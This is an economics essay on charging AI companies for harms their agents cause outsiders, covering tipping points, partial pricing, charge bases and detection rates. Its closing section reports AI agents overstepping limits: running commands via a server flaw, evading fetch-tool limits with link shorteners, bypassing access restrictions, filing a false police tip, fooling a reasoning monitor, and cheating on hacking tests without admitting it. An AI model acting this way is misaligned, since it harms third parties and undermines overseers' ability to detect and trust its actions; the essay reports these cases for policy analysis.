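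Companies probably behave more like the selfish participants. Low prices usually cut emissions in the carbon-pricing schemes that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed, which would be surprising if firms commonly treated a small charge as permission to pollute. But power companies may have had few scruples about emitting carbon dioxide even before they were charged for it.

There is at least one contrary case among organisations. Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues (2008), in *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?*, studied fines on the owners of Norwegian care homes whose patients stayed too long in hospital beds. The delays became shorter when changes to the catchment areas of two large hospitals moved care homes from a hospital that used fines to one that didn't, and longer when care homes moved the other way. The researchers think the fines had weakened the care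 homes' own motivation. But care homes may feel a duty to patients and hospitals that AI companies don't feel towards strangers on the internet.

The information explanation applies to AI more easily because it doesn't depend on guilt. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could not be sure what courts and legislators would do. A law that fixed a fine of $100,000 for each break-in and ruled out other claims would replace that uncertainty with a small, known cost. A charge that leaves existing liability in place avoids this problem. The day-care results are also evidence against starting with a token charge and correcting it later, since lateness did not fall when the fine ended.

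### When harm jumps

The harm itself can also jump. The firm in the earlier example gains 2 − *x* dollars from one more task at *x* million tasks a month. Suppose its agents' traffic slows a network on which a free public archive also depends. The archive is worth $1.7 million a month to its owner and readers, and each task reduces that value by $0.80. If the firm runs more than 1.5 million tasks, the owner closes the archive, and the remaining $500,000 of value is lost too. Tasks beyond that point do no further harm.

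| Price per task | Tasks a month (millions) | Archive | Monthly loss | Share of the gain secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2.0 | Closed | $420,000 | 0% |
| $0.25 | 1.75 | Closed | $451,000 | −7% |
| $0.49 | 1.51 | Closed | $540,000 | −29% |
| $0.50 | 1.5 | Open | $45,000 | 89% |
| $0.80 | 1.2 | Open | $0 | 100% |

A price of $0.49 is worse than no price. The archive closes either way, but at $0.49 the firm also gives up 490,000 tasks that would no longer have hurt anyone. Raising the price to $0.50 keeps the archive open and saves almost half a million dollars a month.

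Pigou's condition, that the benefit of one more task equals its harm, now holds at two levels. At 1.2 million tasks, both are $0.80. At 2 million, both are zero, because the firm has run out of profitable tasks and the archive has closed. A regulator who measured the harm of one more task at 2 million would find none and set no price, although total welfare there is only $300,000 a month, compared with $720,000 at 1.2 million. To choose the better level, the regulator has to compare total welfare at both.

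William Baumol and David Bradford showed in *Detrimental Externalities and Non-Convexity of the Production Set* (1972) that any sufficiently strong external harm can create several such resting points, and that one cannot tell from prices alone which is best. David Starrett's *Fundamental Nonconvexities in the Theory of Externalities* (1972) traced the difficulty to the harmed business's ability to shut down, after which one more unit of the harmful activity does it no further harm.

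Climate scientists expect jumps of this kind, such as thawing permafrost that releases carbon and warms the planet further. In *Economic Impacts of Tipping Points in the Climate System* (2021), Simon Dietz and three co-authors combined earlier models of eight of these tipping points to estimate their effect on the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of all future damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They found that together the tipping points raise this cost by about 25%, with a 10% chance that they more than double it. They thought most of their figures were probably too low, because the models left out some tipping points and many of the ways in which one can set off another. Steve Keen, Timothy Lenton and others objected in 2022 that such modest economic losses could not be reconciled with climate science.

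If tipping points add 25% to the social cost of carbon, a carbon price that ignores them but is otherwise correct has a priced share of 0.8 and secures 96% of the gain by the squared rule. If they double the social cost, the share is 0.5 and the price secures 75%. The rule can still apply because nobody knows exactly where the tipping points lie. Each tonne adds a small chance of crossing one, and averaged over those chances, damage rises gradually instead of jumping. That average is only as good as the estimates of how likely and how costly each jump would be, which Keen and Lenton dispute.

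### Agents and ad-funded websites

AI agents may already be pushing the online advertising market towards a tipping point. Many websites are free because advertisers pay to reach human readers, but an agent that reads a page for its user ignores the advertisements. *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (Hasan, 2025) models how this affects the market. "Lemons" is the economist George Akerlof's term for bad used cars that buyers cannot tell from good ones.

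In the model, a fraction *a* of website visits comes from agents. Advertisers value a human visit at *v* and an agent's at nothing, but they know only the overall fraction, so they pay *v*(1 − *a*) for every visit. Each user sends an agent if the convenience outweighs the personal drawbacks, such as the trouble of setting it up, and ignores the effect on websites. One more delegated visit costs publishers *v* in advertising revenue and earns the AI company a profit of *m*, so the fee that leads users to choose the best level of delegation is *v* − *m*.

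Suppose a human visit is worth 10 cents to advertisers and the AI company earns 2 cents on each delegated visit. The full fee is then 8 cents. Suppose also that delegating saves each user 12 cents' worth of effort and that users' personal costs of delegating are spread evenly from zero to 20 cents. With no fee, 60% of users send agents, and advertisers pay 4 cents a visit. With the full fee, 20% do, and advertisers pay 8 cents.

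Hasan then adds the fixed costs of running a website. If even the strongest publisher needs 7 cents a visit to stay open, agents can make up at most 30% of visits. Keeping them to that share takes a fee of 6 cents, three-quarters of the full amount. Half the full fee leaves agents with 40% of visits and advertisers paying only 6 cents a visit, so every publisher closes, even though the squared rule implies that this fee should secure 75% of the gain.

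Even the full fee may be too low. Hasan derives it by adding up users' convenience, publishers' revenue and AI companies' profits, but leaves out the fixed costs and what readers lose when websites close. If the strongest publisher needed 9 cents a visit, an 8-cent fee would not keep it open. Users would also lose much of the convenience, because their agents would have less to read.

The model shows how a collapse could happen, but not that one is coming. Publishers can also charge agents a toll, and Hasan argues that each would earn more by charging one than by blocking agents or doing nothing. That argument assumes that a toll drives no agents away. The collapse depends on the assumption that tolls alone could never cover a publisher's fixed costs. If they could, publishers might survive on agents' visits without any readers.

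### Limits instead of prices

Economists often recommend limiting an activity directly when harm rises steeply. The standard argument comes from Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator rarely knows exactly how much an activity is worth to a firm. If the regulator sets a price, misjudging that value changes how much the firm does. A cap keeps the amount fixed, but the firm may give up something valuable or keep doing something worthless.

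Let *b* be the rate at which the firm's gain from one more task falls as it does more tasks, *k* the rate at which the harm from one more task rises, and *σ*² the variance of the regulator's error about the firm's gain. When *b* and *k* are constant, a price does better than a cap by *σ*²(*b* − *k*)/(2*b*²) on average. If every task does the same harm, *k* is zero and the price is better. If the harm from one more task rises faster than the firm's gain from it falls, *k* exceeds *b* and the cap is better. Near a tipping point, the next task may do enormous harm, which favours a cap.

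In the archive example, suppose the firm's gain from each task is equally likely to be $0.40 higher or $0.40 lower than the regulator expects. At a price of $0.80, the firm runs 1.6 million tasks if the gain is higher, which closes the archive, and 800,000 if it is lower. The average loss is $207,500 a month. A cap of 1.2 million tasks keeps the archive open in both cases and reduces the average loss to $77,500. Combining the $0.80 price with a hard limit of 1.5 million tasks eliminates the loss, because the price leads the firm to cut back when its gain is low and the limit keeps the archive open when its gain is high.

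The combination works so well only because the regulator knows where the tipping point is. If the archive really closed at 1.4 million tasks, a limit of 1.5 million would not protect it, while a much lower limit would stop tasks worth more than the harm they do. Someone also has to count the tasks, stop the firm at the limit, and divide the limit if several firms share it.

Cap-and-trade schemes divide a limit into allowances that firms can buy and sell, as the EU's emissions trading system does. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose one for the power that AI companies use to run their models for customers. A public body would hand out free allowances each year, which companies could save or trade. The scheme aims to cut wasted computing and carbon emissions and to help smaller companies, which could sell allowances they didn't need. It does not target the harm that agents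 do to outsiders.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would do less computing under their scheme. If a unit of computing costs *a* and an allowance for it costs *b*, a company's computing falls from (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) to (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)), where *k* now describes how quickly more computing improves a model's performance. When *k* = 1 and an allowance costs as much as the computing, the company does 29% less. The formula doesn't include the number of allowances, and they take the allowance price as given, so the same proof would work for a tax of *b*.

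The proposed method of handing out allowances is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a hard limit. Each company's allowances would equal the computing it does, multiplied by a benchmark for power use and an adjustment factor. Companies that did more computing would get more allowances, so the total would have no fixed ceiling. With no adjustment, a company exactly as efficient as the benchmark would get enough free allowances to cover any extra computing, so the price on its growth would be zero. It could still profit by using less power per calculation and selling the allowances it saved.

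The scheme would also cover only computing for customers, not training, so it would not have applied to the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It would not protect ad-funded publishing either, because two companies that use the same amount of power may send very different numbers of agents to websites. A limit meant to protect publishers would have to count the visits.

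## When only some harms or benefits are priced

A charge on one kind of harm can push a firm towards another kind that nobody charges for. The squared rule doesn't account for this because it is based on the assumption that the priced harm is the market's only flaw. AI agents can do many kinds of harm, from break-ins to subtly bad advice, and some of their work benefits people who never pay for it. Any real charge will probably cover only some of these effects.

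### The theory of the second best

In economic theory, markets must meet several conditions to produce the best outcome, such as every price matching the full cost of one more unit. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if a market cannot meet one condition, meeting the others is generally no longer best. Correcting one fault may therefore make things worse. Adding another fault can even help, as *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* points out.

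That essay dismisses the theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes", and the theory is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell how large each distortion is. A review of the field, *Second-Best Theory*, credits Arnold Harberger's approach with bringing second-best ideas into practical cost-benefit analysis. Harberger multiplied the change in each distorted activity by the cost left out of its price, then added up the results.

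A small charge on harm A may lead a firm to do more of an uncharged harm B. The charge then helps only if the fall in A, times the cost per unit of A, exceeds the rise in B, times the cost per unit of B.

Suppose a government charges a firm for incidents that appear in its agents' logs, and the firm responds by moving some work to systems that keep no logs. Logged incidents, which do $1,000 of harm each, fall by 100. Unlogged incidents, which do $6,000 of harm each because they last longer, rise by 20. Outsiders avoid $100,000 of harm but suffer another $120,000, a net loss of $20,000, even though total incidents fall by 80. The same calculation applies when work moves to another country or supplier.

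The test leaves out the firm's own costs because a small charge only makes the firm give up things that were barely worth doing, but those costs matter when the charge is larger. In the next table, each unlogged incident does only $3,000 of harm, so a small charge passes the test. Each extra $10 on the charge prevents one more logged incident, and every five logged incidents prevented still lead to one more unlogged incident.

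| Charge per logged incident | Logged incidents prevented | Logged harm averted | Unlogged harm added | Cost to the firm of preventing them | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 40 | $40,000 | $24,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| $500 | 50 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $12,500 | $7,500 |
| $800 | 80 | $80,000 | $48,000 | $32,000 | $0 |
| $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |

Here a full price on logged harm is worse than no price, and half the full price is close to the best price. If *d* is the number of extra unlogged (B) incidents for each logged (A) incident prevented, the best charge per A incident is the harm of an A incident minus *d* times the harm of a B incident. In the table that is $1,000 − 0.2 × $3,000, or $400. If each B incident did $6,000 of harm, the formula would give −$200, so no positive charge on A incidents would help.

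The adjustment can also raise the charge. Some safeguards, such as limiting what an agent can reach, should reduce logged and unlogged harm together. If preventing five logged incidents also prevented one unlogged incident that would have done $3,000 of harm, the best charge per logged incident would be $1,600, well above the harm that incident does itself.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

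Employers face a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the American dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, so they preferred a fixed wage.

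In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only imperfect measures of the results. With one measured task, the combined gain to the employer and worker is *B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r*α²σ², where *t* is the worker's effort on each task, *B* is its benefit to the employer and *C* is its cost to the worker. The last term is the cost of the worker's uncertain pay, where α is the reward per unit of measured performance, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

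Most people will do some work for a fixed wage, and if only their total effort matters to them, they don't mind dividing it among tasks as the employer asks. A reward for one task makes an hour on it worth more to the worker than an hour on anything else, so the worker spends less time on the others. If the job is worth little without the other tasks, the best reward is zero. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be. They think this helps explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a fixed wage.

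An AI company's safety engineers also have limited time, so a charge on logged incidents would give the company a reason to take them off problems that don't show up in logs. But the argument for weak incentives depends on the company already putting some unrewarded effort into those problems. A company that already ignores unlogged harm can't neglect it further, although it may still move work to unlogged systems. A company that can easily hire more engineers may not have to choose between logged and unlogged problems.

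Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider ways to avoid the trade-off. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another on a fixed wage. It can also restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the task it wants done. A regulator could similarly charge for logged incidents and forbid agents to work on systems without logs. Or it could subsidise safeguards against harm it can't price, much as Greenwald and Stiglitz suggested subsidising fire extinguishers because insured homeowners have too little reason to prevent fires.

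### How closely a measure follows true value

George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) presents a related model in which an imperfect measure leads people to put effort in the wrong places, and expresses the mismatch as an angle. Let *f* be a list of how much one more unit of each activity adds to true value, and *g* a list of how much it adds to measured performance. If both lists are drawn as arrows, the angle θ between them satisfies cos θ = (*f* · *g*)/(|*f*||*g*|). The cosine is 1 when the measure rewards activities in the right proportions, 0 when it is unrelated to true value, and negative when it tends to reward the wrong things.

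If the cost of every activity rises along the same straight line and risk doesn't matter, the best reward per unit of measured performance is (|*f*|/|*g*|) cos θ. It achieves a fraction cos² θ of the gain available from a perfect measure. A regulator can double the charge to make up for a measure that captures only half of every harm, but no charge can correct a measure that points in the wrong direction.

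For example, a firm might be able to prevent 100 incidents that each do $1,000 of harm, at costs spread evenly from zero to $1,000. It might also be able to keep another 100 incidents out of its logs without preventing them, at the same range of costs. At a charge of $1,000 per logged incident, the firm spends $50,000 on preventing $100,000 of harm and another $50,000 on hiding incidents, so society gains nothing. At $500, it spends $12,500 on preventing $50,000 of harm and $12,500 on hiding incidents, for a net gain of $25,000, half of the $50,000 available if hiding were impossible. The charge rewards prevention and hiding equally, so the angle is 45 degrees and cos² θ is 0.5.

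### The switch to diesel cars

European car taxes are the best-documented case of a price on one harm increasing another, unpriced harm. In the 2000s, many governments began to tax cars according to their carbon dioxide emissions. A diesel car emits about 20% less carbon dioxide per kilometre than an otherwise identical petrol car, but more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and contribute to smog. European limits on nitrogen oxides were three times as high for diesel cars as for petrol cars, and diesel cars often exceeded even these on the road.

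In July 2008, Ireland began basing its car taxes on carbon dioxide emissions instead of engine size. The annual tax ranged from €100 for the lowest-emitting cars to €2,000 for the highest. Within a month, diesel cars made up about 80% of new registrations. *Vehicle Tax Design and Car Purchase Choices* (Petrov and Ryan, 2019), using the United Kingdom as a comparison, estimates that the reform cut the average rated emissions of new cars by 8 to 11 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and raised diesel's share by 18 to 29 percentage points. *Environmental effects of a vehicle tax reform* (Ciccone) finds that a similar pattern followed in Norway, where the reform cut emissions by about 7.5 grams per kilometre and raised diesel's share by about 20 percentage points.

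The Irish study *Co-benefits?* (2013) projected that by 2020 the reform would leave carbon dioxide emissions from all private cars 7% lower, and their nitrogen oxide emissions 28% higher, than they would otherwise have been. Cleaner engines were reducing nitrogen oxide emissions anyway, so the reform slowed the decline rather than causing a rise.

Percentage changes in different pollutants don't show whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Linn (2019), in *Interactions between Climate and Local Air Pollution Policies*, compared the two using new-car registrations across Europe from 2002 to 2010. The harm from extra nitrogen oxides and particulates roughly cancelled the benefit of lower carbon dioxide emissions, leaving roughly no net benefit to offset whatever buyers gave up by choosing different cars. The OECD's *An assessment of the social costs and benefits of vehicle tax reform* is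 less critical of the reform in Ireland, concluding that the shift to diesel reduced its overall benefits.

Taxing fuel instead of cars would have raised nitrogen oxide emissions much less. In an earlier version of the research, Linn (2016) simulated a tax on the carbon in fuel and a tax on cars' emission ratings, setting each to cut new cars' carbon dioxide emissions per kilometre by 1.3%. The car tax raised nitrogen oxide emissions per kilometre by 3.6%, and the fuel tax raised them by only a tenth as much. Fuel prices were less likely than car taxes to make buyers switch to diesel. A fuel tax also discourages driving, an effect the simulation left out.

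Economists can sometimes predict such shifts. In *The Impact of Tax Reform on New Car Purchases in Ireland*, Hennessy and Tol (2010) modelled how buyers with different mileages choose between cars. Their model implied that diesel's share would rise from 25% to 58%. The paper came out two years after the reform, but a similar exercise beforehand could have warned the government. Ireland eventually priced the other harm too. According to the Society of the Irish Motor Industry, cars registered after 2019 incur a separate charge for each milligram of nitrogen oxides they emit per kilometre.

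Nobody has estimated how a charge on one kind of agent harm would affect the others. A regulator can still ask what firms would do instead and whether those alternatives are more harmful. Ireland could look up both pollutants in a car's official test results, but many AI harms have no comparable test, so a regulator may not notice a shift from one harm to another until much later.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

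Some people worry that governments may discourage work that does more good than harm if they charge for outside harm but ignore outside benefits. For example, an agent that fixes a flaw in free software protects everyone who uses the software, but the agent's maker collects at most a fee from one customer.

The firm in the earlier example gains 2 − *x* dollars from one more task when it runs *x* million tasks a month, and each task does $0.80 of harm. If each task also brings outsiders $0.30 of benefit, the best charge is $0.50. Compared with that, charging the full $0.80 costs society $45,000 a month and charging nothing costs $125,000, so pricing the full harm is still much better than charging nothing. If the outside benefit is $0.60, the best charge is $0.20. Charging the full $0.80 then costs society $180,000 a month, and charging nothing costs $20,000. The two options are equally bad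 when the outside benefit is half the harm.

In debates about AI liability, sceptics argue that pricing only some effects could easily be worse than pricing none, because so many of AI's effects are impossible to calculate. If chatbots change the result of an election, nobody can say what that was worth, or even whether it was good or bad. Governments would then charge for the few harms they can measure, and the charge could do more harm than good if AI also has larger benefits that they can't measure.

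Defenders of liability accept that this could happen but deny that it is a general reason not to price known harms. They see no reason to assume unmeasured effects are as large as measured ones, and they expect many of AI's benefits to come as ordinary products that people pay for. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, bases the case for liability on the external harm that advanced AI may do. The sceptics reply that unmeasured effects are by definition the ones people overlook, so nobody can know they are small. They add that ignoring a large effect can be harmful even if the effect is as likely to be good as bad.

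Uncertainty about the unmeasured effects makes any policy less accurate, but it doesn't favour doing nothing. A regulator who is unsure of the harm does best to charge its average, and an unknown effect that is equally likely to do $1 of good or $1 of harm leaves that average at $0.80 a task. The sceptics need a reason to expect the unmeasured effects to be good on average.

There is some evidence of this for innovation in general. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. But most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Because those consumers are buyers, much of that value is not an external benefit of running one more task. The estimate is therefore a better argument for subsidising research than for leaving a finished agent's harm unpriced.

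Charging for harm also doesn't have to mean losing the benefit, because a firm can make each task safer. Suppose a safeguard costs $0.10 a task, halves the $0.80 of harm and leaves the $0.30 of outside benefit unchanged. If the government charges a flat $0.50 a task, the difference between the original harm and the benefit, the firm gains nothing by adding the safeguard. If it charges for the harm and separately pays $0.30 for the benefit, the firm saves $0.40 in charges for each $0.10 it spends. The defenders are right that known harms should be priced whatever the benefits, as long as the charge falls when the harm does and someone pays for the benefits. Paying for benefits can be hard because they are often events that didn't happen, such as an attack on software that an agent had already fixed.

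### Firms that already sell too little

In *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969), James Buchanan gave another reason why a full price can be too high. A firm with few competitors sells less than is best for society, because selling less keeps its price up. Charging it for pollution makes it sell even less.

In the running example, suppose a single firm sells all the tasks, and when it sells *x* million a month, a buyer would pay 2 − *x* dollars above cost for one more. Without a harm price, competing firms would sell 2 million tasks a month, but the monopolist sells only 1 million because selling more would mean cutting the price for every buyer. With $0.80 of harm per task, the best number for society is 1.2 million, so the monopolist already sells too few, which costs society $20,000 a month. A full harm price cuts its sales to 600,000 and raises that cost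 to $180,000.

A more harmful product still needs a charge. If each task causes $1.50 of harm, the best number of tasks is 500,000, and a charge of $1.00 per task leads the monopolist to choose that number. Charging the full $1.50 reduces the number of tasks too far but still achieves 75% of the possible gain. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann argued in 1984 that the gains from taxing pollution would usually be much larger than the losses from weak competition.

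American cement makers provide a test because they emit a lot of carbon dioxide, have few competitors nearby and, on the coasts, compete with imports. *Market-based emissions regulation and industry dynamics* (2016), by Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, models how these firms would change production and capacity, and when they would close, if they had to pay for carbon. In the model, charging the full social cost of carbon could reduce welfare. *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, their summary in Microeconomic Insights, puts the loss at $18 billion if a ton of carbon dioxide does $30 of damage and firms must buy all their permits.

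At $45 of damage per ton, the best tax was $15 inland, where cement makers face little foreign competition. That is a priced share of one-third, and market power accounts for most of the gap between the tax and the damage. On the coasts the best tax was only $5, because imports would replace much of the lost production. Adding a tax on the carbon in imports raised the best coastal tax to $25, still only a little more than half the damage. These results come from simulations. Most current estimates of the social cost of carbon are far above $45, and the case for a substantial charge is stronger at those values.

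The right size for the discount depends on how firms reduce harm. A. H. Barnett showed in *The Pigouvian Tax Rule Under Monopoly* (1980) that the best charge equals the harm minus a discount, which is the firm's mark-up multiplied by the output lost for each unit of harm avoided. Cement makers have few ways to cut emissions without making less cement, so their discount is large. An AI company that can avoid most harm by adding monitoring or restricting access would lose little output, so its best charge would be close to the full harm.

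It is also unclear whether AI companies sell too little. Only a handful train the most capable models, which suggests market power. But some make no profit and may be selling below cost to win customers. A company that sells below cost sells too much, so the case for a discount no longer applies.

The textbook remedy for a polluting monopolist is to tax its pollution and subsidize its output, as Chen and Karney (2025) explain in *Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination*. Regulators often lack the power to pay the subsidy. Chen and Karney find that the loss of output is sometimes less worrying than Buchanan feared, because a well-designed policy can also narrow the gap between the prices a firm charges households and industry. In some of their simulations, these two effects cancel out, leaving only the gain from lower emissions.

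Giving firms permits in proportion to their output works like such a subsidy, and in the cement model it did better than making firms buy all their permits. A government could similarly charge AI companies for harm and return the money according to how much work their agents do. A company that prevented harm would keep what it saved on the charge, while the average company's costs would rise much less than without the rebate. But a rebate for each task would reward companies for splitting one job into many small tasks, so the government would need a measure of useful work that is harder to inflate.

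## Measuring the harm and tracing it to a firm

To charge a firm according to the harm its agents cause, a regulator or court has to decide which harms to count, find out which of them have happened, and establish whose agent caused them.

### What to count

Faivre and Cen set three requirements for the charge base of a tax meant to change behaviour. Officials must be able to verify it from records, the taxpayer must be able to reduce it, and it must come close to measuring the harmful activity. None of the obvious charge bases for a tax on AI agents meets all three requirements well.

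| Charge base | How closely it follows harm to outsiders | How easy it is to count | How a firm could cut its bill but not the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Closely, if the charge depends on the damage | Hard, because many go unnoticed | Hide them |
| Tasks | Loosely, because some tasks are far riskier than others | Fairly hard, because a task has no standard size | Merge several tasks into one |
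| Tokens | Loosely | Easy where companies already bill by the token | Drop checks that use tokens |
| Compute | Loosely, though it includes training and testing | Fairly easy in large data centres | Move the computing abroad |
| Revenue | Hardly at all | Easy, because firms already report it | Record the income under another product |

A tax on the tokens that companies sell would fall mostly on customers' use of finished models. As Faivre and Cen point out, it would miss the development of new ones. That is a serious gap, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A tax on revenue would also miss tests, since they earn nothing. A tax on purchases of computing would cover tests, but companies with their own data centres could avoid it. A government could also tax internal use, but it would have to charge a fixed amount per unit of computing, because a company using its own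 machines pays no price that a percentage could be based on.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood also discuss taxes on tokens and computing. According to Faivre and Cen, that work is about how governments can raise and redistribute revenue as income shifts from workers to the owners of capital. A tax with that aim needs a base that grows with the AI industry, even if that base doesn't rise and fall with harm.

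A token tax might even make agents less careful, because an agent that checks its work before submitting a form uses more tokens and so is taxed more. Of the five, only a charge on incidents rewards firms for every safeguard that works, but it also rewards them for keeping incidents out of their logs.

### How much of the gain a charge base can secure

Jacobsen and colleagues show how to compare charge bases using linear regression. For each type of product, the researcher records the true harm and the charge base, such as fuel consumption. The regression finds the straight line that predicts harm from the base with the smallest sum of squared errors, and the government uses that line to set its charges. The loss from a wrong charge grows with the square of the error, so this line also gives the smallest loss.

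Let *h* be the harm of each type of product, *h̄* the average harm and *t* the charge given by the regression line. The regression's R² is 1 − Σ(*h* − *t*)²/Σ(*h* − *h̄*)², the fraction of the variation in harm that the line accounts for. Under certain conditions, R² is also the fraction of the attainable gain that the charge achieves, with gain measured relative to a flat charge equal to the average harm rather than to no charge.

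In an earlier example, half of a firm's tasks did $0.40 of harm each and the other half did $1.20 each. Suppose the firm's tasks fall into four equally common types.

| Type of task | Tokens | Harm | Flat charge | Best charge based on tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a document | 10,000 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $0.56 |
| Filling in web forms | 20,000 | $1.20 | $0.80 | $0.72 |
| Writing a long report | 30,000 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $0.88 |
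| Changing settings on servers | 40,000 | $1.20 | $0.80 | $1.04 |

With no charge, the loss is $400,000 a month, and a flat charge of $0.80 reduces it to $80,000. The best charge based on tokens is $0.40 a task plus $0.16 for every 10,000 tokens. Its R² is 0.2, so it removes a fifth of the remaining $80,000, or $16,000. Compared with no charge, the flat charge removes 80% of the loss and the token-based charge removes 84%. A charge on tokens alone, without the fixed $0.40, would leave a loss of about $77,000, only slightly less than the flat charge leaves.

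In the two more harmful types of task, the agent can change something on another computer system. Charging $1.20 for these tasks and $0.40 for the others would remove the whole $80,000 loss. In this example, knowing whether an agent has permission to make such changes is worth five times as much as knowing exactly how many tokens it uses. Small random errors in the charge would matter little. If it were 10 cents too high on some tasks and 10 cents too low on others, the loss would be $5,000, and the charge would still achieve 94% of the gain over a flat charge.

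The results for cars show the same contrast. Errors in the laboratory tests reduced the gain by less than 5%, while ratings that ignore how long cars last had an R² of only 0.29. But Jacobsen and colleagues found that a policy on refrigerators lost little by ignoring regional differences in how much carbon dioxide power plants emit.

Random errors matter even less when a firm cannot predict them. If courts award too much in some cases and too little in others but the right amount on average, a firm that cares only about its average bill has as much reason to take care as it would if every award were correct. But a charge that always misses the same kind of harm gives firms no reason to prevent that harm.

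R² has this meaning only under three conditions. First, the charge must not change the harm of each unit. Second, demand must be linear in price, at least between the actual charge and the ideal one. Third, errors in the charge must be unrelated to how strongly demand responds to prices, and close substitutes must not tend to have similar errors. If they do, R² understates the gain, because buyers rarely switch between products that the charge misprices differently. Like the squared rule, the method assumes that the harm is the market's only flaw.

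The first condition is doubtful for a token tax. If the tax leads firms to drop safety checks, the harm per task rises and the regression overstates what the tax achieves.

To apply the method to agents, researchers would need to sample tasks of each type and record each task's tokens, computing and permissions, along with the money value of any harm it did, including harm that nobody complained about. For cars, Jacobsen and colleagues averaged over at least 200 scrapped vehicles of each model. If one task in 1,000 harms an outsider, a sample of 200 tasks has an 82% chance of containing no harm. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 100 incidents, or 100,000 tasks of each type. AI companies have logs of that many tasks, but often only the victims know how much damage was done.

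### Charging more because some harms go unnoticed

Suppose an agent does $1,000 of harm and the detection rate *p* is one in four, where *p* is the fraction of harms that are noticed, traced to a firm and charged for. A firm that pays $1,000 whenever it is caught expects to pay $250 per harm. The priced share is then 0.25, which by the squared rule secures only 44% of the gain from full pricing. For the expected payment *pF* to equal the harm *h*, the charge *F* must be *h*/*p*. Here that is $4,000, four times the harm, and the firm must be able to pay it.

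A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued for this multiplier in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998). In their scheme, the victim's loss of $1,000 is ordinary compensation and the other $3,000 is punitive damages. They thought punitive damages were unnecessary after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, because Exxon could not have escaped detection.

The detection rate, *p*, depends on several steps. If victims notice 60% of harms, investigators trace half of those to a firm, and courts charge the firm in 80% of the traced cases, *p* is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.24. Tracing every harm that victims notice would double *p* to 0.48 and halve the charge needed.

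A regulator who misjudges the detection rate *p* sets the wrong price. With a fourfold charge, the priced share is 0.5 if firms are caught one time in eight and 2 if they are caught half the time. Charging double the harm loses far more of the gain than charging half of it, so a regulator unsure of the detection rate should be wary of very large multipliers.

Firms can also change the detection rate. A company that expects to pay four times the harm it reports has a strong reason to stop searching its logs. Louis Kaplow and Shavell showed how to avoid this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A firm that reports a $1,000 harm pays $1,000, while one that conceals it has a one-in-four chance of being caught and paying $4,000. Both expect to pay $1,000, so a small discount for reporting makes it the better choice. The scheme gives a firm a reason to report harm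 it has found, but less reason to look for harm that outsiders would probably never discover.

### How many harms come to light

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic warned the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then, and found it in their records marked as spam. A charge that depended on victims' complaints would have missed this tip.

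Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real websites. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says these cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. A flat charge per incident would also make a firm pay as much for a shortened link as for a command run on someone else's server.

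Anthropic's search for more serious incidents gives some idea of how much a company can miss. In July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. In August, while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts, filtering them down to 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found the same four cases and no others as severe.

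Finding all four known cases is encouraging but weak evidence that none remain. A search that missed a third of such incidents would still have a 20% chance of finding all four. Different searches may also miss the same cases. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the most worrying of the four, because the monitor accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. Investigators also cannot rely on asking the model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, caught five models cheating on hacking tasks and that most of them would not admit it.

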